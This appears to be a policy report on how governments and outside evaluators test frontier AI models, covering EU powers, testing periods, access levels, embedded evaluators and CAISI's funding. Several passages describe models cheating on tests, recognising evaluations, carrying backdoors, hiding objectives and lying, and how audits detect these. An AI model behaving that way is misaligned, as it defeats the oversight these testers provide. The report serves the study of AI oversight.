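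### The European Commission's power to evaluate

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a serious danger on the scale of the whole EU market. No American agency has this right under the order. The office can require access through the customer interface or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

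The rules are public and cover more than hacking. Axios points out in its account of the White House framework that developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents to regulators. The framework has no process for reporting incidents publicly.

The Act does not, however, require developers to wait for the Commission to test a model before they release it, and the Commission normally has to ask for documents before it asks for the model. The Commission may learn of a model during training, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the Act's computing threshold, but this notice does not let the Commission run the model. An American agency may therefore get a model from a cooperative developer sooner than the AI Office does, while the AI Office is better placed to get one from an unwilling developer.

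The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, says that at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, uses the same number for substantially new systems. The longest review under the American order is 30 calendar days, or 20 to 22 weekdays, which is about the minimum that the Code calls appropriate for most cases.

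### How long testers have had

Published testing periods fall well short of that. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists them from system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, with human spot checks, and miclchen tells readers to check the originals, so the list is best treated as a guide to those documents. The table gives the list's main entries. Its last column converts each period into working days, using exact dates where the list has them and otherwise counting a week as five days.

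| Model and release | Tester | Published period | Working days, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI), September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI), February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI), August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 15 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI), November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic), November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 |
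| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic), November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days | 6 |

Only GPT-5 comes close to the recommended 20 working days of access. METR received a first version on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release on 7 August, and worked on it for three of those weeks. If METR kept access until the day before release, it had the model for exactly 20 working days, but miclchen could not tell from public information whether it did. By contrast, UK AISI had less than a sixth of the recommended time for Opus 4.6.

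These figures show no clear trend. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week to three weeks during 2025 and then fell to two. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days to three working days between one Opus model and the next. OpenAI began recruiting experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before its release, and outside testers worked with versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before launch, but the system cards don't give the length of any one tester's access. Many other models went through outside tests of undisclosed length, which might have been longer or shorter, so the table can't give an industry average.

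The figures are also a poor guide to how much testing took place. CAISI had Opus 4.5 for a week, and the system card reports at least two to three days of red-teaming in that time, in which testers deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. The version tested may also differ from the one the company releases. The list ends with GPT-5.5, so it doesn't cover the models of autumn 2026.

### What a short period rules out

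In a week, a tester can connect a new model to existing tests, run them and compare the results with its predecessor's. That is enough for some questions, especially if the tester has practised on an earlier model. But if the first results are puzzling, the tester has to design new experiments, which take longer.

Anthropic gave Apollo Research a first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. It expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. The decision is not evidence that the model was either dangerous or safe, but it meant that the public had no formal assessment from a specialist in deceptive behaviour when the model came out.

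New experiments are becoming more important because models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, described the difficulty to Axios in July 2026 for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. If a tester suspects that a model is behaving well because it has recognised the test, repeating that test won't show how the model would otherwise behave. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, said of standard hacking tests that if every model scores 95%, the companies may be training on the benchmark. A team with one week can run an existing benchmark but would struggle to build a harder one.

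Frequent new versions also use up testers' time. Apollo received two versions of Opus 4.6 within three days, and SecureBio assessed two versions of GPT-5.5 within eight days. With each new version, testers must repeat their work or assume the earlier results still hold.

A short period also leaves the developer little time to act on the results. METR finished testing o1-preview on 9 September 2024, and OpenAI released it three days later. If METR had found a serious problem, OpenAI could have postponed the release, but it could hardly have retrained the model and had it retested by the planned date. METR shared its preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release, which gave OpenAI more time but still not much. CAISI's agreements allow it to continue testing after release, so agencies can still warn users and network defenders about what they find, but attackers may also have the model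 by then.

### Why testers get so little time

In the same July article, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often have to share one connection to the model, which has a usage cap, so they can't use even those days fully. Most of the people complaining are anonymous, and they have an interest in getting more access, but the three working days for Opus 4.6 suggest that their complaint has some merit.

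Chan blames the fact that the system is voluntary. Testers depend on companies for access to private models and, as he put it, "have to stay on their good side". If an evaluator insists on four weeks, the company may refuse access and can look for a less demanding evaluator.

Axios attributes the time pressure to the race to get new models to market, and quotes no developer defending short testing periods. UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025. miclchen quotes Anthropic acknowledging that this was "fairly short notice", a description that does not explain why the notice was short.

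Developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so an early test may examine a version that no customer will ever use, while a test of the final version has to fit into the last few days. Developers could cite this as a practical difficulty, but a developer could avoid it by finishing the model and then waiting four weeks to release it. The obstacle is that waiting puts the developer at a disadvantage while competitors release their own models, and a voluntary agreement with one company does not slow the others.

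Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, wants outside testing to happen during training, because he thinks release is "just no longer the important barrier for harm". The attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test, supports his view. The White House framework instead calls for testing models as close to release as possible.

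## What outside testers may do with a model

How much testers learn in those days or weeks depends on what the developer lets them do with the model. Many can only send it prompts and read the replies. The company's own researchers can also look inside the model, retrain it and consult records of how it was made, so they can learn more in the same time.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

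*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels and describes what a tester can find with each.

With black-box access, a tester sees the model's outputs but none of its internals. The developer can still give a tester much more than a customer gets by switching off the filters that block dangerous prompts, supplying a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse, and showing the reasoning the model writes before it answers. This is enough to find many dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards. The written reasoning also helps a tester tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it refused or underperformed.

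Black-box testing can miss dangerous behaviour because nobody can try every prompt. It has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Even with the right prompt, rare behaviour takes many attempts to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries, a tester needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token. If the dangerous answer is a single word, a tester who can see these probabilities may need only one query to find how likely it is. Grey-box testers may also be able to fine-tune the model by briefly training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed, so it gives testers a better idea of the worst the model could do if misused.

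With white-box access, a tester can read and change everything that happens inside the model as it produces an answer, and can retrain it towards any objective. The tester can then search for internal signs of lying, or for abilities that the model never shows in its replies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites a 2025 exercise in which researchers trained a hidden objective into a model and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's training data and weights (the numbers that make up the model) succeeded, while a team that could only send prompts failed. But the paper also cites a comparison of lie detectors in which white-box methods were only slightly better than black-box ones.

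### What testers get in practice

Most outside testers of closed models have had black-box access, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Some have had more access; OpenAI, for example, has in the past let testers fine-tune models and see token probabilities. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

The usage caps on testers' shared connections further weaken black-box testing, since 3,000 tries is a lot of usage if each is an agent task that runs for hours. Deeper access could partly make up for this, because token probabilities give a more precise estimate from fewer samples.

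Testers may also have to work on an unfinished model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final release candidates. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. An early checkpoint lets testers start sooner and prepare their tools, but a reassuring result may not hold for the finished model.

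Testers often lack documentation too. Information about the training data can help them guess what a model may have learned, and information about its tools and permissions can help them judge what it could do once in use. With the company's own test results, they could see where their findings differ. Developers share little of this, and testers often can't verify what they receive. OpenAI once told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. As far as Charnock and colleagues could tell, no frontier company had given evaluators more than minimal information about training data.

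Government testers have had better access to safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI several versions of their safety filters, along with design details and lists of known weaknesses. The companies had a direct interest in sharing these because the testers were looking for flaws the companies wanted to fix.

The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without explaining what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

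| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box, including written reasoning and versions without safeguards | Mostly minimal, with more on safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning | Substantial, such as detailed testing methods | Significant jumps in ability |
| 3 | White-box | Comprehensive, including full internal test reports | Step changes in ability, or when the decision to release depends on the tests |

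They read the Code as requiring at least the first level, and think companies could already offer the second without serious security risks. The first level includes at least 20 business days of testing, and most of the tests with published dates were shorter than that.

Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can generally replace another. For example, a backdoor may be very hard to find from a model's outputs, even for a tester who has all the training data. If they are right, a developer that withholds access to a model's internals can't make up for it by offering more queries or more computing power.

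### An experiment on how much access an audit needs

Goyal, Cen and Ho tested this kind of substitution by simulating audits with a "probe", a small neural network that receives whatever the auditor can see and learns to give the auditor's verdict. They varied the probe's size, the number of queries it got, and how deep its access to the audited model went. If two combinations of these resources gave equally good audits, an auditor could trade one for the other.

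The researchers started with access to the model's final answer. They then added the score or probabilities behind it and, in further steps, the model's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), beginning with the one nearest the output. They ran every combination 64 times with different random starting points.

| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
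| Question | How differently does the model treat two groups on average? | Did the developer report the model's real answer, or its answer to another input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 open-weight language models |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | From 100 to 3,000 conversations with each model |
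| Size of the probe, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

In the fairness task, each classifier predicted a yes-or-no outcome, and the probe estimated the gap between its average predictions for two groups. Larger probes reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the final answers alone gave a fairly accurate estimate. More data and compute could therefore replace deeper access in this task, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs and the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

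They could not do so in the manipulation task, in which the developer is dishonest. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant, but the developer shows the auditor the model's answer for a similar applicant who was accepted. The researchers chose the substitute inputs to make the false answers plausible. They scored the probe by how often it would rank a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only the answers scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many queries it had.

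Averaged over all query and probe sizes, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe also received the number behind the answer, and by another 0.06 with the last hidden layer. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, perhaps because it keeps traces of the real input that later layers lose. Even with all of these, the average score was only about 0.69. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, mainly once the probe had access to some internals.

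The third task is the closest to what frontier evaluators do. Goyal and colleagues used conversations with four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. In some, the model had hidden instructions to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A false reply counted as a lie only if the model otherwise answered correctly about the same statement. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the hidden instructions.

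The hidden layer nearest the output raised the average score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With no hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90 from 3,000 conversations. With one, it scored 0.92 from 100 conversations and 0.98 from 3,000, so adding one layer helped slightly more than a thirtyfold increase in data did. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The averages hide a large difference between models. Using only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, where each additional layer improved the score. Mistral's was also the only model for which more data could make up for missing hidden layers. An access rule based on tests of one model could therefore be wrong for another.

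The results suggest a compromise for a developer worried about protecting its secrets. If one layer gives most of the benefit, an auditor looking for lies could ask for access to only that layer.

That compromise looks weaker when Goyal and colleagues test their probes on kinds of lies they weren't trained on, such as a model denying that it knows something because the user has stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models lied by changing their answer to a question under similar pressure, the probes for Meta's and Mistral's models did no better than guessing. More data usually made the results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, and deeper access sometimes did too, probably because the probes had learned details specific to the lies in their training data. An overseer with a new frontier model would have the same difficulty,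 since nobody would yet have labelled examples of how it lies.

The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, far simpler than a frontier model. The third used real language models, but only ones that anyone can download, and benchmark conversations instead of a realistic audit. "Compute" meant only the number of parameters in a probe, which never exceeded 200,000. METR's investigators at OpenAI, by contrast, used an entire frontier model to read transcripts. The finding that larger probes rarely helped in two of the tasks is therefore weak evidence about whether a stronger AI tool could make up for shallow access.

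### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and has access closer to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised such access to outside evaluators in September 2026 and compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

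Anthropic gave a six-member METR team company equipment and a place to work (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's risk analyses but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

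Under the previous terms, Anthropic had much more control over what METR published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. For METR's November assessment of research speed, Anthropic could remove only non-public information. It still made heavy redactions, but METR had seen far more confidential material, so there was more to remove.

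The terms let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether METR's findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of what it means.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

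Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise of employee-level access on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out agreements covering four organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that OpenAI had not done what Altman promised. Transluce, a non-profit research lab and one of the four, also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

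| Evaluator | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six staff spend four months checking whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model earns rewards for its actions) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
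| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests over six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | The internals of models, which it analyses on its own platform |

Goodfire studies what happens inside AI models, and its work at OpenAI involves more than the black-box access that most outsiders have had. This work is also the least like an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

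The Chinese financial site 金融界 reports in *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026) that evaluators who handle sensitive material have to work in OpenAI's offices on company devices. The evaluators can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information. A safety committee of the board can read the full reports.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement with OpenAI under which Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The paper calls Apollo's right to describe the conditions of its work "meta-transparency"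 and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will have access to at least one internal-only model, but the agreement forbids it to publish any results about such models. If it found a serious problem in one, it could tell OpenAI's executives and the board's committee, but the public would not learn of the problem from Transluce's report. Regulators might not learn of it either, because the agreement does not require that they receive the full version of the report.

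### Whether evaluators can use the models as tools

Evaluators also need AI for their own work, especially when they have thousands of long transcripts to read. Of these evaluators, METR comes closest to having the strongest models. AI companies give it model access and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. During the 11-week assessment at Anthropic, METR used the tokens mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

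METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's unreleased models during that assessment, which ended on 29 October. The six embedded staff may now have better access. If Anthropic's risk team uses the company's best internal model for its own analysis, METR's staff should be able to do the same, because they have near-equal access to tools, but this is an inference from the general terms.

The evidence that outside testers may use a model as a tool in their work is weaker at OpenAI. Transluce can run some of its own tools and tests on the models it receives, and OpenAI covers the cost of computing. This lets Transluce study an internal-only model, but the published terms don't mention using that model to read transcripts or check OpenAI's other tests. Apollo will receive the "tools and compute" it needs for independent testing, which might or might not include a strong model for analysis.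 METR can choose its own searches and experiments within the training run it is examining, but it is also unclear what it may use to do them.

The distinction could determine how much of the material anyone examines. Transluce will have six weeks and many transcripts. If its staff must analyse them with a weaker model than OpenAI's researchers use, they may miss things that OpenAI could find in the same files.

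### Trade secrets and goodwill

Companies have some good reasons for these restrictions. Goyal and colleagues list research showing that people with ordinary query access can extract training data from a model or train a cheaper imitation of it. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and white-box access might let someone reconstruct its weights. Logs and training data can contain users' private information. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator could misuse a version of the model without safeguards, for example to help with a cyberattack.

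Evaluators who work for several companies could also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. METR now has staff at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so this is a practical concern for both.

Many of these risks are manageable. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators run approved kinds of analysis through an interface. It can give them temporary accounts, record what they open, and keep the most sensitive documents in a reading room. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These measures take staff time, but they are routine in other industries. They do less to stop a published report from revealing a useful research idea, so companies would probably still redact reports even if the security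 problems were solved.

For evaluators, the main problem is that the company decides whether they can work at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. He also doubts METR's independence, because METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. He wrote this in September, before Anthropic announced its terms, and losing the veto does limit the company's control over publication. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for the work, and it has publicly disagreed with the company about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold. This is some evidence of independent judgement, but it does not answer the point about authority, because Anthropic could still decline to renew the arrangement.

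OpenAI's terms leave the company with similar power. It approves each Transluce staff member who takes part, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and it decides on every request for more access. Transluce can appeal to the board's committee, which most testers can't do, but the committee is part of the same organisation. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have a legal right to be on site, so a bank can't remove them.

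Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger number of outside auditors who are more independent but see less. Their results favour outside auditors for questions about a model's average behaviour, which anyone can check with enough queries. To catch a developer that manipulates its answers, an auditor needs to see the model's internals, and has to get that access from the same developer.

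## Money, computing power and technical staff

An oversight body with permission to use a frontier model still has to pay to run it and employ people who know what to look for. When a developer lends a model for testing, a small budget limits how much the testers can do in the few days they have. Money matters even more when the body uses a model in its own work, because it has to buy access like any other customer unless the developer donates credits.

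### CAISI's budget

CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal 2026, the US budget year that ended on 30 September. Congress provided $10 million, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The other $5 million was half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which usually pays for new computer systems at federal agencies.

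Neither part of CAISI's funding is secure. The statement accompanying the 2026 spending law sets aside "up to" $10 million for CAISI, a ceiling rather than a guaranteed amount, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so unless NIST found money elsewhere, CAISI's funding fell by a third on 1 October. ABC News put it at $10 million a year in November. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Congress extended the life of the loan fund in September, but the extension did not itself give CAISI a new loan.

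| Annual amount | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| $10 million | CAISI's appropriation for fiscal 2026 |
| About $15 million | That appropriation plus half of the loan |
| $20 million | The amount in a House bill that would write CAISI into law |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a minimal centre |
| $27 million | The president's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a fully equipped centre |
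| About $100 million | What the House bill's sponsor thinks CAISI needs |

IFP based its two estimates on the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives CAISI. With $26 million, CAISI could run its core tests on new American and foreign models, for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and hidden backdoors, but would have little capacity to work with industry or the intelligence agencies. With $84 million, it could run a much wider set of tests more often and carry out every task the plan gives it. The largest item in that budget is $24.6 million a year for developing tests and standards. Running the tests and monitoring the field would cost another $13.7 million.

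IFP reached these figures by talking to people at leading evaluation organisations and comparing its staffing estimates with staffing at bodies such as UK AISI. The larger estimate, $84 million, is close to UK AISI's budget, but this is weak evidence that the tasks would cost that much, because IFP used UK AISI as a model. IFP also assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so CAISI can move the staff who built them to other work. That looks optimistic now that models can recognise tests and get nearly full marks on some standard ones. If CAISI has to keep rebuilding its tests, even $84 million may be too little.

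The president's request for fiscal 2027 is close to IFP's smaller estimate. It would add $16 million to a base of $11 million and support 34 new AI posts, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). About $5 million of the increase is for researching frontier models and publishing evaluations of them. Officials later told CAISI to pause reports of that kind. IFP notes that the administration prepared the request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out.

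### What Congress has done since

By early December the request had not produced any money. President Trump signed a stopgap law on 2 September to fund the government into December (Williams, 2026, *Trump signs bill funding the government through December*). Such laws generally continue the previous year's spending, which for CAISI means a rate of $10 million a year. This one expires on 11 December. As of November, funding levels for the rest of the year were still unsettled (Irene Ngun, Stand Up for Science Foundation, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*).

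The House Appropriations Committee approved its fiscal 2027 spending bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 12 November. The Senate version would give NIST $1.1 billion, according to a summary by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which has no separate figure for CAISI.

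A separate House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give CAISI a permanent basis in law. It would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports, but Congress would still have to provide the money in its annual spending bills. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 in June.

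Several members thought $20 million was too little. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million and then withdrew it. According to FedScoop, he explained that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI would need. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites a House rule that stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriators, which was $20 million for CAISI. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the increase. The Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said much the same in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*. OpenAI, which perhaps has the most to fear from CAISI's tests, has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, so opposition from the company doesn't seem to be the obstacle.

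If Congress does not act, the administration can move money itself. IFP mainly suggests using NIST's research account, which it puts at about $1.1 billion, with roughly 70% of it flexible. But the proposed budget, which includes $27 million for CAISI, would also cut NIST as a whole from $1,847 million to $854 million. Most of that cut comes from one-off projects that were due to end and a programme for small manufacturers that the administration wants to close. Excluding the one-off projects, the research account would still shrink by about 14%, so CAISI would be competing for money with laboratories whose funding was being cut. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-time expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, and other agencies could pay CAISI to run evaluations for them.

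IFP also supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST's work. The foundation could pay for fellowships and joint projects faster than Congress does. It would also let AI companies help fund the body that tests their models, so it would need strict rules about who pays for what.

### Comparison with UK AISI

UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. ABC News reports that CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of UK AISI's. The ratios differ because Transformer includes half of the loan in CAISI's funding ($15 million) and ABC News leaves it out ($10 million). Both ratios imply that UK AISI's budget is somewhere near $80 million to $90 million.

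On Transformer's figures, UK AISI also has up to twice as much money per employee as CAISI, which leaves more for salaries, computing power and outside contracts. The gap is even larger relative to each government's budget. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year on CAISI to match the share of the government budget that Britain spends on UK AISI.

Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This is at best weak evidence that the difference in resources affects results, because CAISI can test models in classified settings and may have reported its findings privately, and because the vulnerabilities found also depend on what each body was looking for. Still, a larger team with more money per head would probably find more in the same few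 days.

METR gets free tokens from AI companies, which let it use far more AI than it could afford to buy. An agency that pays for its own tokens may therefore have less AI for everyday work than a much smaller private auditor.

### What a researcher's AI use costs

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives an idea of what intensive working use costs. The company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which are what an outside customer would pay before any discount. Assuming 250 working days a year, the annual cost is:

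$2,400 × 250 = $600,000

At that rate, CAISI's entire $15 million would buy AI for 25 researchers and leave nothing to pay them.

IFP's plans show how much of a realistic budget might go on computing. They set computing power at 8% of the cost of personnel and overhead, and contracts and grants at another 10%. If B stands for personnel and overhead, the total for the larger plan is:

B + 0.10B + 0.08B = $84 million

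B is then about $71 million and the computing budget about $5.7 million, enough for nine or ten people who use AI as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher. With the same proportions, the $26 million plan would include $1.8 million for computing, enough for about three people, and CAISI's 2026 budget would include about $1 million, enough for one or two. CAISI's real spending on computing is not public and may differ a good deal from these proportions.

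The larger plan would pay for about 185 employees, if each costs the $350,000 a year that IFP assumes. That leaves roughly $31,000 of computing power for each, about a twentieth of what the median OpenAI researcher used. Giving all 185 as much AI as that researcher used would cost $111 million, more than the entire plan. At list prices, a researcher's AI use at OpenAI now costs more than IFP expects a government scientist to cost in total. IFP wrote its estimate before OpenAI published its figure, and treats computing as a small addition to wages.

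The comparison has several weaknesses. OpenAI pays only the cost of running its own models, not the list price. If that cost were a tenth of the list price, $5.7 million would supply about 95 people. But CAISI is a customer, so the list price, less any discount it negotiates, is a better guide to what it would pay. OpenAI's researchers may also use AI more freely than they would if they had to find the money themselves. And many of CAISI's employees write standards, brief officials or run the office, and don't need nearly $2,400 of AI a day.

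An investigation can need much more. The three people who examined the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of credits. If they used it all during their six days at OpenAI, they averaged about $22,000 per person per day, roughly nine times the company's median. The $1 million that CAISI might have for computing would pay for two investigations of that size in a year, with little left for anything else.

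OpenAI donated those credits, and developers could do the same for agencies. This would remove much of the cost, but the size of an investigation would depend on how much the company under investigation was willing to give. Donated credits are usually for the donor's own models, so an agency that wanted to check one company's logs with a rival's model would need the rival's help or have to pay for access itself.

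### Pay and hiring

Even with a larger budget, CAISI would find it hard to match industry pay. IFP's plan assumes an average salary of $195,200 for technical staff, which was the maximum on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. Benefits and other costs bring the total to about $350,000 per person. IFP expects senior researchers and team leaders to need more. NIST can pay them above that maximum by appointing them to special posts for senior scientists or hiring them outside the normal civil-service rules, but each such appointment takes a larger share of a small budget.

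Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the House Science Committee in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants CAISI to attract them for "tours of duty", which might suit researchers who would accept lower pay for a year or two but not for a career. But CAISI would regularly lose people who had learned its tools and have to train their successors. Short-term staff may also expect to return to the companies whose models they are testing.

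The difference in pay is likely to grow. Heckman (2026) reports in *Shutdown threat lifted as House passes stopgap spending bill* that the president plans to freeze most federal workers' pay at 2026 levels from January.

Funding delays slow hiring before anyone can apply. The administration asked for its 34 new AI posts in April, and in early December Congress had still not funded them. In those eight months, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Once Congress provides the money, NIST will have to advertise the posts, choose candidates and, for classified work, wait for security clearances. In June, Obernolte proposed an amendment to let CAISI hire enough technical experts to do its job, but he withdrew that one too.

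CAISI can get some staff sooner by borrowing them. Other agencies can lend staff without charge, and a federal law on staff exchanges allows temporary assignments from outside the federal government. IFP regards both as stopgaps that together would not be enough for even the minimal centre.

CISA has lost more than 1,000 employees, a third of its workforce, during Trump's second term, and its budget has shrunk by billions of dollars, according to Matishak and Smalley (2026), in *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain*. It has had no Senate-confirmed head in that time. Executive Order 14409 still gave it new duties, including setting up the review of frontier models and helping others obtain AI tools. In this condition, CISA would probably struggle to put a new model to use quickly even if it received one on the first day.

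### CAISI's leadership

CAISI has had three heads since April 2026. The first, Collin Burns, was a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer says people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

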